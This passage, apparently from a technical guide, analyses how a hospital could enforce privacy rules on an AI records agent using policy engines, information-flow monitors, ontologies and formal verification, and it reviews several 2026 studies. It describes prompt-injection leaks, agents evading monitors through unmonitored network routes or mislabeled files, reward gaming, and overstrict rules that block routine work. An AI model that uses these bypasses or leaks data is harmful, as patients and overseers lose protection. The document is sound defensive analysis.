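| Hostile | Specific tools with hand-coded checks | 0% | 86% | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to broader coverage. With the hand-coded checks in place, no run broke any of the 23 rules, so they count the runs that Cedar still blocked as violations of the rest of the policy. Some probably were, but a blocked action is a violation only if the rule that blocked it is correct, and they don't report anyone judging the blocked actions individually. A single rule that blocked every write would score 100% in each line of the last column, matching or beating the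 pipeline. The ordinary tasks are routine work that a hospital wants done, so blocking 253 of the 259 runs that attempted a write is a reason to suspect the rules.

Many of the blocks came from two rules in the Cedar files, which fired 416 times each. They block any write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has just confirmed it. The policy does require confirmation, but the recordings apparently seldom contain one in the form the rules require, so the rules block correct and incorrect writes alike. A live agent might ask for confirmation after a refusal and then succeed, but a replay can't show this because the recorded agent never receives the refusal.

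Another rule is harder to defend. It came from the earlier team's software, fired 280 times, and refuses any order for a test or service with a stated priority other than "stat", meaning immediate. A second rule, from the policy, refuses "stat" orders unless the user has asked for urgency. Together they allow only urgent orders and orders with no stated priority, so users can't place an order marked "routine". A search for contradictions may miss this because some orders still go through, but trying to order an everyday blood test marked "routine" would reveal the problem.

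The rules also seem too loose in places. A prescription requires the user to have confirmed an allergy review, but according to the comments, the supporting software looks for words such as "checked" or "none" in the user's earlier messages. A user who had written "none" about something else might meet this requirement. With raw web requests, the Cedar rules also blocked fewer runs than had violated the hand-coded rules. If both figures describe the same 300 ordinary runs, Cedar let through at least 26 runs with a known violation.

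Other comments describe faults in earlier versions. One version blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for them. Another listed the banned purposes for viewing records, so an agent could get around it by giving an unlisted purpose, such as "quality improvement".

To measure correctness, the hospital needs cases with known answers and two error rates, one for harmless requests refused and one for prohibited requests allowed. Suppose the privacy officer selects 50 requests that should be allowed and 50 that should be refused, and the rules refuse 90 of the 100. That 90% block rate could mean the rules refused all 50 prohibited requests and 40 harmless ones, or that they refused all 50 harmless requests and released ten documents that should have stayed inside the hospital.

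Mondl and colleagues warn that, in their experience, teams in high-stakes settings tend to write policies that are too strict, and developers may then switch the protection off entirely.

### Rules for responding to incidents

Similar faults appear when a model writes rules for what to do after something has gone wrong. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses rules with three parts: the tool that triggers a check, a description of the incident, and the steps to contain it and recover. The rules are in structured English rather than formal logic, and the agent's own model interprets them. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote the rules and the researchers tested them without correcting them.

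| Type of agent | Incidents detected with hand-written rules | Incidents detected with GPT-5's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Does household tasks in simulation | 100% | 96.0% |
| Uses a web browser | 93.6% | 88.6% |

GPT-5 came fairly close, but it had been given three hand-written rules and examples of risky tasks from the same datasets, so the test may overstate how well it performs. The separate runs also produced slightly different sets of incidents.

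Xiao and colleagues found three faults that needed human correction. Some rules were too specific, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which would miss other dangerous objects. Some were too abstract, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire, which could flag someone heating a potato. Others prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted. The hospital might get a rule telling the agent to recall an email sent to the insurer, when it needs a phone call to the privacy officer instead.

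The hand-written rules caused no false alarms in tests with 85 safe tasks. The study reports no such test for GPT-5's rules, which is unfortunate because overly abstract rules are the most likely to cause false alarms.

### A checklist of test cases

The hospital's test set should contain at least one case of each of these kinds, and preferably several:

| Kind of case | Example | Expected answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
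|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | The insurer asks for Holm's discharge letter, and a complete consent register has no entry | Refuse | The ban is missing or doesn't cover this document type |
| Clear permission | Holm's family doctor asks for the letter, and her signed form names that doctor | Send | The rules are too strict |
| Boundary | Holm's consent ends on June 30, and the same request arrives on June 30 and July 1 | Send, then refuse | The code handles the last day wrongly |
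| Exception | Dr Pinto asks for the letter while treating Holm in an emergency, and again a week after the treatment has ended | Send, then refuse | The exception is missing, or never ends |
| Combined exceptions | Dr Pinto, in the emergency, asks for note 417 and has Holm's written consent to receive it | Send | A priority between rules is missing |
| Missing information | Dr Pinto, in the emergency, asks for document 88, whose type nobody has recorded | Hold, and call a person at once | The program treats "unknown" as "no" |

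Someone who hasn't seen the code should write the expected answers from the handbook, noting the sentence that supports each one. If the programmer writes them, a misreading of the handbook will probably appear in both the code and the answers, and the test will pass. It also helps to write cases in pairs that differ in one fact, as with the two dates, because a rule set that refuses everything will fail one case in each pair.

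The set should also include the eight combinations of consent, emergency and psychotherapy note. For longer rules, the hospital could have two people or models translate the text independently, use a solver to find cases where the translations differ, and add those cases to the set. It should keep the whole set and rerun it after changes.

When the privacy officer and the person writing the answers can't agree on what the handbook requires, the handbook's wording may be at fault. Here, replacing "This does not apply to psychotherapy notes" with "The emergency exception does not cover psychotherapy notes" fixes the problem and will make the rule clearer to the nurses too.

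## Connecting the ontology to an AI system

The tested rules have no effect until the hospital connects them to the records agent. It could put a policy engine between the agent and the hospital's software, give the model the ontology to read, or use formal rules to score a model's output during training. A hospital can combine these connections, but they justify different amounts of trust:

| Connection | When the rules apply | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
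|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Before each action | A forbidden action doesn't run, if it reaches the engine and the engine has the right facts | That the rules and facts are right, or that every action reaches the engine |
| Ontology as context | While the model works on a request | The model received the definitions | That the model follows them |
| Rules as a training signal | Before anyone uses the model | The outputs that earned full reward passed the checks | How the model behaves on new requests |

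### AgenticRei, step by step

Joshi and colleagues named their June 2026 prototype, which uses the Rei policy language, AgenticRei. Suppose the insurer has talked the records agent into sending it note 417. AgenticRei would handle the attempt like this:

1. **Extract.** It intercepts the tool call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource: the records agent, sending, and note 417. It works from the structured call, so the wording of the insurer's request makes no difference. It also attaches the resource's class and drops any credential from an issuer that the policy doesn't trust.
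2. **Evaluate.** The engine looks for matching rules, including rules about any wider class to which the resource belongs, so rule 1 covers note 417. The verdict is "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule matches, "default-deny". A timeout or software fault also produces default-deny.
3. **Apply.** If the verdict is "permit", the call runs. Otherwise it doesn't, and the agent receives a message describing the violation.

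Rule 1 depends on the recipient, which the subject, action and resource don't include. The hospital would have to attach the recipient to the request as an additional fact, as AgenticRei already does with credentials.

A "permit" verdict can carry an obligation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security. The hospital could permit an emergency release and require the agent to tell the privacy officer. AgenticRei adds the obligation to the tool's result, where the agent will read it. It also records a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes. A dispensation can cancel the obligation. In a banking example, the agent must file a report on a large payment unless the other party belongs to an exempt class.

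The engine always issues the duty, but the agent still has to carry it out. If the hospital needs a log entry for every release, it would be safer to have the email software write the entry itself.

Each check finishes within 10 milliseconds, a delay that a person waiting for a language model to answer would hardly notice. The reasoning query takes less than one millisecond, and most of the rest is communication between programs on the same machine. These measurements are preliminary and the example ontologies are deliberately small, so the hospital should time its own rules.

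There is much less evidence about safety. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the prototype with worked examples but don't measure how many violations it prevents or how many harmless actions it blocks. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and the team is still connecting it to production agent software.

The examples also contain mistakes. The policy on health data consists of one prohibition and default-deny. As printed, it would block an agent from reading any data, even data unrelated to health, so the agent would be refused even if the class reasoning failed. In the payments policy, the only permission requires treasury approval, so the agent would need approval for even the smallest purchase. Every approved payment would also trigger the report, regardless of the amount. These mistakes are easy to fix, and a few test cases that should end in "permit" would have revealed them.

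### Whether common policy languages could do the same

Joshi and colleagues say that current production engines mostly cannot express rules like these. Whether that is true depends on what "express" means.

For class reasoning, the hospital could run a reasoner in advance and store with each document the full list of its classes. An ordinary engine would then need only a single rule that blocks sending any document whose list includes HealthInformation. When a subclass is added to the ontology, the hospital reruns the reasoner but does not need to change the rule. AgenticRei is fast because it also computes class memberships in advance and then looks them up.

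Default-deny can also partly replace priorities. In the paper's example, an organization bans the export of regulated data, and a higher-ranked permission admits agents with a credential from a named authority. Under default-deny, the permission alone gives the same verdicts. But the hospital would lose the written ranking, which an auditor can inspect and a higher authority can control.

The claim is strongest for obligations. Joshi and colleagues say that people writing policies in Rego or Cedar must write a separate rule that checks whether the earlier duty was done, and link the two by hand. They call this a workaround, so they accept that it can work. Their abstract lists XACML, an older standard for access rules, among the languages that cover only permissions and prohibitions, but they also acknowledge that it has obligations. They object that XACML doesn't track whether anyone fulfills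 the duty.

So the claim is too strong about verdicts, but fair about what an author can write directly and keep in one place. A hospital that already runs Cedar could get the right answers for rules 1 to 4, but would have to build its own way to track duties.

### Rules about what influenced an action

In AgenticRei's examples, the decision about each action depends on that action's own details. If the agent reads note 417, writes a two-line summary in a new email, and sends that to the insurer, the resource is now the email, which nobody has classified.

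Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this problem with a system that first appeared in February 2026 and that a later version of the paper calls FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which a rule can refer to itself. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts. For the hospital, the rules might look like this:

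```
sensitive(E) :- health_information(E).
sensitive(E) :- depends_on(E, F), sensitive(F).
deny(A) :- sends_outside(A), sensitive(A).
```

The first line marks any event that contains health information as sensitive. The second passes that label to everything that depends on a sensitive event, through any number of steps. The third blocks anything sensitive from being sent outside. The summary depends on note 417, so FORGE blocks the email regardless of the file's name. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission, so the consent and emergency exceptions would have to go in the third line.

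These labels spread easily. A language model reads the whole conversation each time it writes, so FORGE links each new message to everything in that conversation. If the agent opens note 417 and then tries to email a supplier about printer paper, these three lines block that email too. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately accept extra links because they can only cause unnecessary refusals, while a missing link could hide a leak.

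The experiments show both the protection and its cost:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| A document with hidden instructions to leak a secret file | 5 leaks in 5 trials | 0 in 5 |
| Five agents querying a drug database that requires prior approval | 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials | 0 in 15 |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

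In the leak test, the agent without FORGE had an explicit instruction not to leak data. The hidden text presented the leak as a mandatory audit, and the agent leaked the data every time. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, so a current model would probably resist more often.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. The table shows results with FORGE's more permissive policy, which checks whether the user asked for each action and where its details came from. Under a stricter policy, which blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. With a much simpler defense, in which a model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of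 ordinary tasks. Many businesses would prefer the simpler defense, but a hospital might not, because it can't take back a disclosure.

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Without these, the attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this experiment. The records agent could similarly disclose Vera Holm's diagnosis by typing it into a chat with the insurer.

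In customer service tests, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop, which fits the earlier finding that code checks needn't reduce task success. A typical decision took under a millisecond with 32 agents running at once, so speed is no reason to prefer either FORGE or AgenticRei.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts describe events correctly. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the monitored email tool by opening its own network connection. A hospital that gives its agent a command line therefore also has to block other routes out of its network.

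### Grounding errors

Both systems depend on grounding, the decision about which class a real document, person or action belongs to. If that decision is wrong, even correct reasoning leads to a wrong verdict. Actions can be misclassified as easily as documents. Suppose the agent has a tool called "create link" that makes a file visible to anyone with the address. If nobody has classified this action as disclosure, the engine won't apply rule 1 to it.

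Suppose 10,000 of the hospital's documents fall under rule 1, and the program that classifies them gets 2% wrong. Then 200 documents fall outside the rule. What happens to them depends on the wrong class and on the engine's default:

| Class recorded for the document | Documents | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Can leave | Stay |
| Staff schedule, which no permission covers | 30 | Can leave | Stay |
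| Press release, which the agent may send to anyone | 50 | Can leave | Can leave |

Default-deny reduces the number of exposed documents from 200 to 50. It can't protect the other 50 because an explicit permission covers the class they were assigned. Document 88, which may be a psychotherapy note but is recorded only as health information, has the same problem in an emergency.

The drawback is that the engine also refuses to send some harmless documents, which might include the visitor parking map. If the hospital has 4,000 harmless documents and 5% have no recorded class, the engine refuses to send another 200. If somebody asks for each of them once and a refusal takes five minutes of staff time, the hospital's staff spend almost 17 hours on these refusals.

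An average error rate of 2% can also be misleading. The mistakes may be concentrated in one type of record, such as handwritten notes from the psychiatric ward, and people can look for mistakes to exploit. Someone who discovers that the classifier relies on file names could ask the agent to save a record as "press release" and then send it.

The hospital could run a second classifier and release a document only if both agree on its class. Two classifiers trained on the same files probably make many of the same mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, 100 documents in 10,000 would still get through. If their errors were independent, and they made the same wrong choice whenever both erred, only four in 10,000 would (2% of 2%). The pair would also withhold more harmless documents, because either classifier can cause a refusal.

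It is usually better to record a document's class when someone creates it. A therapist who opens a psychotherapy form has already chosen the class, so the software only has to save it. This doesn't help with old files or scanned letters. It also doesn't settle how changes in a model's own concepts might affect a classifier, which is a maintenance question.

### What a guard has to observe

Better reasoning can't always make up for missing information. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) consider a guard, a program that accepts or refuses an action based on what it observes. They prove that a guard can accept every allowed case and refuse every forbidden one if and only if its observations distinguish every allowed case from every forbidden one.

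A guard gives the same answer whenever it observes the same thing, so if an allowed case and a forbidden case produce the same observation, it must get one of them wrong. If no such pair exists, each observation has only one correct answer, which the guard can look up.

Suppose the insurer asks for Holm's discharge letter, and there are three possible situations:

| Situation | Consent register | Ward's phone log | Correct answer |
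|---|---|---|---|
| Holm signed a form and hasn't changed her mind | Consent | Nothing | Send |
| Holm signed a form, then withdrew her consent by phone | Consent | Withdrawal | Refuse |
| Holm never signed a form | Nothing | Nothing | Refuse |

A guard that checks only the register can't distinguish the top two rows, so it must either send the letter in both cases or refuse in both. If it checks only the phone log, it can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one. A guard that checks both sources can answer correctly every time.

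Alglave and Cousot also describe the most permissive guard that never accepts a forbidden case. It accepts an observation only if the action would be allowed in every situation that could have produced that observation. With the register alone, this guard would refuse every release based on consent, which makes rule 2 useless. The hospital could instead accept some risk, which might be reasonable if patients rarely withdraw consent by phone, but it should then stop describing the check as exact. A more capable model reading the same register might guess better, but the register doesn't show which patients have phoned.

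The theorem also limits the reasons a guard can give for a refusal. A guard with only the register can report that it couldn't confirm that Holm's consent still applies, but it shouldn't report that she withdrew it, because she may not have.

Choosing the smallest sufficient set of sources is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. A hospital with 12 possible sources has only 4,096 combinations, so a computer can try them all. Listing the possible situations is harder. The guarantee covers only the situations on the list, and this list omits a forged signature.

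The 50 documents recorded as press releases are another example. An engine that uses only the label cannot distinguish a real press release from a mislabeled record. It also needs other information, such as the text or the department that created the file.

### The ontology as context

A policy engine can stop a bad email, but it can't help the agent write a good one. For that, the hospital can give the model the relevant definitions before it answers. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested this in 1,800 runs. Three models did 50 tasks in finance, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. Each model did every task three times under each of four conditions. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 is perfect:

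| What the model received | All industries | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the industry | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Eight paragraphs of plain text | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| The structured ontology | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| The structured ontology, with a second model grading the answer | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The ontology helped a lot compared with nothing. Plain text scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for this model. Luong Tuan and Sanyal point out that they extracted the plain-text paragraphs from the same ontology, so the text was tidier than what a search of a company's files would return. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that a model benefits from the formal structure itself. The ontology did have a significant advantage with one of the other models, Gemma 4, but only in how well answers fitted the role the model was given.

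The ontology helped most where the models had the least prior knowledge, raising scores by 0.28 to 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries, compared with about 0.12 in the English-language ones. But it sometimes lowered scores. On a question about security levels for payment cards, the score fell from 1.00 with no added information to 0.42 with the ontology. The hospital should therefore give the model local definitions, such as whether the laboratory across the road is "outside", and leave out general medical terms that any current model can already interpret.

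These scores are weak evidence about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer against reference answers taken from the ontology, so the test partly measures whether a model can repeat what it has just read. The measures covered terminology, figures, citations of regulations and fit with a role, but not whether an agent obeys a prohibition. Luong Tuan also built the platform. The leak test by Palumbo and colleagues is more relevant to safety, because that agent had the right instruction in its context and still sent the file.

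Luong Tuan and Sanyal also use the ontology to choose which tools an agent can see. Hiding a tool is a stronger restriction than asking the model not to use it, provided the software also rejects calls to hidden tools.

They also propose checking answers against the ontology, but haven't built this. One version would accept an answer unless it contradicts the ontology. If the agent told the insurer that Holm consented on May 3, and the ontology contained nothing about that day, the answer would pass. For claims that matter, the hospital would want a stricter test that accepts only what the records support.

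### Formal rules as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald propose using formally verified law as a reward for training legal AI. A model translates legal text into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes, and a small checking program scores the result:

- Full marks go to a translation that is well formed and passes a set of test cases.
- Partial credit goes to one that is well formed but fails the checks.
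- A badly formed translation gets nothing.

Training would use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at translating the same text. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the adjusted scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The model becomes more likely to produce translations like the best one and less likely to produce ones like the worst. If all four attempts fail equally, the comparison provides no training signal, so the system draws new ones.

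A model that learns from human or AI graders may learn to write answers that merely sound right. The checking program is attractive because it doesn't reward a translation for sounding right, and it gives the same translation the same score every time. Heydari and Leowald say that the reward is therefore "non-gameable in the relevant sense".

That is true of the properties the program checks. But if every consent form in the test cases names the person asking for the document, a translation that ignores the name would get full marks, and training would make that mistake more common. Heydari and Leowald also plan to score a translation's faithfulness by turning it back into ordinary language and comparing it with the source. A language model would presumably do this, which brings back some of the problem they wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that the formal version may contain the wrong rule.

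The formal language can also make a sensible translation fail. In Catala, the program reports a conflict if two exceptions to the same rule both apply. If a translator wrote rules 2 and 3 as separate exceptions, the program would report a conflict whenever Dr Pinto had both an emergency and Holm's consent, even though both exceptions permit the release. The translator would have to combine the two exceptions to avoid this.

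This proposal has no benchmark results. Its supporting evidence includes a study in which GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala code from French tax law 88.8% of the time, but valid syntax doesn't show that the code encodes the law correctly.

Even if it works, it will produce a better translator of rules but won't make an agent obey them. A hospital could adapt the idea by training the records agent in a simulation and rewarding it when it finishes a task without the policy engine blocking anything. The agent would probably attempt fewer forbidden disclosures, but it might also learn that documents labeled as press releases always get through. If the hospital later changed rule 4, the agent would still act as it was trained to under the old rule, so the hospital would still need the engine.

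### Specifications over a model of the world

All of these connections use rules about what the agent does or writes. An older and more ambitious proposal is to write rules about what happens as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

- A world model predicts how the AI's actions will affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
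- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The hospital's specification might be that nobody outside the hospital learns a patient's diagnosis from the agent without a valid exception. An envelope that shows the HIV clinic's name could break this rule even if the letter inside were blank. To check it, the verifier needs a model of what a neighbor could infer from an envelope. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to inspect such models, because a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. They rank possible world models from opaque trained simulators, through models that experts have fully audited, to models verified against the laws of physics.

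Small errors in the model add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand. An agent that sends a thousand letters a week would need a very accurate model, or a specification that depends on very little of the model.

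The most common worry about this proposal is that words such as "harm" are hard to specify, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at some length. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases, as they do with any open-textured term. A designer can substitute something measurable, but a capable planner may then satisfy the measure without preventing the harm. If the hospital measured harm by the number of confidential documents sent outside, the agent could keep that number at zero and still disclose their contents by reading them aloud over the phone.

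Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to define what the system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but the difficulty matters more for an approach that promises a guarantee. They also expect better AI to help, for example by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ, much as the comparison of nine translations did. This should work well for finding ambiguities, but it can't determine which reading people ought to choose.

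Their most convincing reply is to begin with narrow properties, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. The rule that the agent may send patient documents only to addresses in the hospital's directory is similarly narrow and requires no definition of harm. They also recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so it has no reason to keep pursuing a higher score. A prohibition fits this well, because an agent that sends nothing fully obeys rule 1.

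Dalrymple has also directed Safeguarded AI, a program at the British government research agency ARIA. ARIA (2025) announced that the program would stop investing in specialized AI systems that use its mathematical tools and instead expand the tools themselves, because frontier models had improved faster than the program's designers expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products quickly. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program now concentrates on this toolkit and on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is moving to an advisory role.

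Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because its requirements are often easier to state than "do no harm". The hospital could set a similarly modest goal and have an AI agent use such tools to prove that the policy engine never permits the release of a psychotherapy note without consent. The proof would cover every possible request, including ones that no tester thought of. It would still assume that the note is labelled correctly, and the hospital would need a new proof whenever somebody edited the rules.

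## Maintaining the ontology

Someone will have to edit the rules quite soon. A legislature amends the privacy law, new software produces an unfamiliar kind of document, the privacy committee settles a dispute about what a word means, or a nurse notices that the agent keeps making the same mistake. In each case a person changes a line in a file, but the cases differ in who may approve the change, how fast it has to be made, and what happens to the agent's earlier decisions.

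### From proposal to retirement

A change goes through five steps:

1. Somebody writes a proposal with the new wording, the reason, the source and the start date.
2. The drafters analyze its impact. They list everything that depends on the wording, including subclasses, rules, priorities, the program that classifies documents, and any vocabulary that a partner clinic has mapped to the hospital's. They also run the tests and list every verdict that would change.
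3. The person with the last word on that term or rule approves or rejects the list of changed verdicts.
4. The hospital releases a numbered version and moves the policy engine, the classifier and the agent's instructions to it together.
5. It retires whatever the change replaced.

When a law changes, the hospital has little to decide. If the state limits every consent form to one year, the drafters can use the links from rules to source sentences to see that rule 2 needs revising. The legislature has already approved the rule, so the privacy officer approves only the translation. The law also sets the start date, so the engineer should load the new version before that date and set it to take effect then.

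Software that transcribes consultations is harder to handle, because no rule mentions transcripts. The proposal for a new class will probably come from someone whose request the engine refused. A transcript of a therapy session might be a psychotherapy note, depending on who keeps it and where, so the privacy officer needs legal advice before approving a class. Until then, the agent can withhold transcripts and pass urgent requests to a person. When the class is released, someone has to label the existing transcripts and check whether the agent has already sent any.

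Settling a dispute changes the ontology less. The committee had never ruled on halal meal orders, which reveal a patient's religion. If it now decides that they are health information, the drafters propose a new scope note that includes the committee's reason. In their impact analysis, they look for other orders to which the same reason applies, such as kosher meals. The committee approves the wording, and the old note stays on file with an end date. The agent's earlier decisions can stand because the question was still open when it made them.

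When the hospital finds an error, it should stop the harm before doing the paperwork. If the code has been accepting consent by phone, the privacy officer should be able to suspend releases under rule 2 the same afternoon. The drafters then propose a correction, search the log for every release that depended on the mistake, and send the corrected version through approval and release. They also mark the faulty version so that nobody restores it during an outage.

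When the hospital retires a term, it should keep the old name, add an end date and a pointer to the replacement, and reject any new rule that uses the old name. If it deletes the class DeviceLog instead, last year's log entries refer to nothing. Later reusing the name for something else is worse, because those entries then refer to the wrong thing.

### Which date counts

Brazil has amended its 1988 constitution more than a hundred times, so a query for the text of Article 6 must specify a date. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) describes a model from Brazil's Federal Senate that treats the constitution as one lasting work with a chain of dated versions and gives each article its own chain. On February 14, 2000, an amendment added "housing" to the social rights in Article 6. The model records this as an event that cites the amending clause, ends the 1988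 version of the article and creates a new one. Inserting a new provision only creates a version, and repealing a provision without replacing it only ends one. Articles that the amendment didn't change keep their existing versions.

The program works out a version's period of validity from the event that created it and the event that ended it, if there was one, instead of storing the period with the version. This avoids the common mistake of adding a new version and forgetting to close the old one.

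The model keeps apart two dates that people easily confuse. Valid time is when a norm has legal effect, and transaction time is when the official system recorded it. Here is an invented case where they differ:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 10 | The committee decides that consent forms expire after one year |
| July 1 | The new rule takes effect |
| July 5 | The agent sends Vera Holm's letter to the insurer, relying on a form that is 13 months old |
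| July 8 | An engineer enters the new rule in the ontology |

The release broke the rule in force, but the engine correctly applied the only rule it had. If the hospital stored only the July 1 date, the engine would seem to have malfunctioned, and if it stored only July 8, the release would seem to have followed the rule.

The hospital also has to record which facts a rule covers. If the committee had limited the new rule to forms signed after July 1, Holm's older form would still have been valid. De Martim calls this applicability and gives the example of a tax law that is in force in October but covers only taxable events from January. A milder criminal law can also cover acts committed before it existed.

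Language models have trouble with such questions. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) treats the choice of version as a separate task, because a dispute that begins after a revision may still fall under the earlier law. Searching for relevant text doesn't solve the problem, because similarity doesn't show that a norm is obsolete (*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, 2026). Last year's rule 2 and this year's might differ by four words, so the agent's search should filter by date before it compares text.

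### Repeal and annulment

Suppose that in February the head of research lets the agent send records to a university, and in April, after the agent has made 30 releases, the committee withdraws the permission. If the committee repeals the permission, it ends in April and the 30 releases remain lawful. If the committee annuls it, perhaps because the head of research never had the authority to grant it, the permission is treated as if it had never existed. The 30 releases then had no legal basis, and the hospital may have to tell the patients.

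Ordinary methods for revising a set of beliefs don't handle this difference well because they don't represent time. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo) therefore adds time to defeasible logic. Retroactive changes need two timelines, one within each version of the legal system and one for changes to the system itself. But *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo, 2010) later found that revision methods can capture significant aspects of repeal and annulment under some restrictions.

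To preserve both timelines, the hospital must not overwrite the record. The ontology as it stood on March 3 permitted a release that day, but the ontology after the annulment shows that the same release was not permitted. An auditor needs the earlier version to judge whether the agent followed its rules, and the later version to decide what the hospital owes the patients.

### Recovering the rules behind a past decision

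If an auditor asks about Holm's letter of July 5, the hospital can reconstruct the decision like this:

1. Using only what the ontology contained on July 5, find the version of each rule that was valid that day.
2. Repeat the search with everything that the ontology contains now.
3. Retrieve the class definitions, the priorities, the consent register and the letter's recorded class in the same two ways.
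4. Run the engine on both sets and compare the results with the verdict in the log.

The July 5 set permits the release, which matches the log, and today's set forbids it, so the week's delay in entering the rule caused the fault. If the July 5 set had given a different result from the log, the hospital would have failed to save something that affected the decision. The missing item would likely be the output of a language model, which may differ on a second run, so the log should include each class that a model assigned.

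*Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) finds the text for a given date by going back to the latest version before that date and reusing the parts that haven't changed. A program that does this also has to check for repeals, which create no new version. Otherwise, a search for the latest text would return a rule that has been repealed.

These models recover texts, but the hospital still needs the matching code. De Martim also describes extracting events from old legislation as a significant practical challenge. A hospital that numbers its versions from the first day avoids most of that work.

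### A regression test

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to find out what else has moved. Suppose the hospital wants the agent to send reports of infectious diseases to the public-health authority. The drafters add an exception and rank it above rule 1:

```
r5: health_information, outside, public_health_report ⇒ permitted
r5 > r1
```

With consent, emergency and psychotherapy note, there are now four conditions and 16 combinations. In the eight without a report, rule 5 doesn't apply and nothing changes. In the eight with a report, the old rules permitted five and forbade three, and the new rules permit all eight. So three verdicts change:

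| Consent | Emergency | Psychotherapy note | Public-health report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted |

The drafters wanted the top row. The other two let the agent send a psychotherapy note to the authority without the patient's consent. Rule 4 doesn't prevent this, because in the version used here it only switches off the emergency exception. (A general ban on sending these notes would have left both cases undecided.)

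The drafters must confirm that they intended all three changes. They might have a reason to include therapists' notes, for example if a note were the only record of a patient's tuberculosis. But the authority needs only the diagnosis, so the drafters will probably want to exclude the notes. The bottom row is an odd case because the recipient would have to be both the authority and a clinician treating the patient in an emergency. A public-health doctor at an outbreak could be both, so the drafters still need to decide what the rule should be.

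To exclude the notes, the drafters add "¬psychotherapy_note" to the conditions of rule 5. The program must then prove that a document is not a psychotherapy note before using the exception, so the prohibition still applies to document 88, whose type is unknown. When they rerun the test, only the top row changes.

The 16 combinations don't show how often each case occurs, and one changed combination might affect no real requests or several hundred. To find out, the hospital can replay last month's requests under both versions.

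A change to a classifier needs a different test. When the hospital replaces the model that sorts its documents, the new one may classify some of them differently even though no definition has changed. The hospital should run both models on the same labeled documents and list every document they classify differently, because the new model can be more accurate on average and still make new mistakes.

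### AIRO, VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

Two public ontologies were developed while the EU AI Act was still changing. AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, defines general terms for describing AI systems and their risks under the act. VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, adds long lists of specific purposes, risk sources and documents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains how Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues built both at Trinity College Dublin, working through seven successive texts of the act between April 2021 and July 2024.

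The general concepts hardly changed in that time, but new subclasses kept appearing. The team had begun with a single ontology, found it increasingly hard to manage and reuse, and split it into AIRO, which now has 56 classes, and VAIR, which has 402. The hospital could do the same by keeping the classes its rules mention, such as HealthInformation, separate from the long list of document types.

Each definition also links to its source. When the standards body ISO replaced its 2009 risk management vocabulary in 2022, the team had to update the links but not the design.

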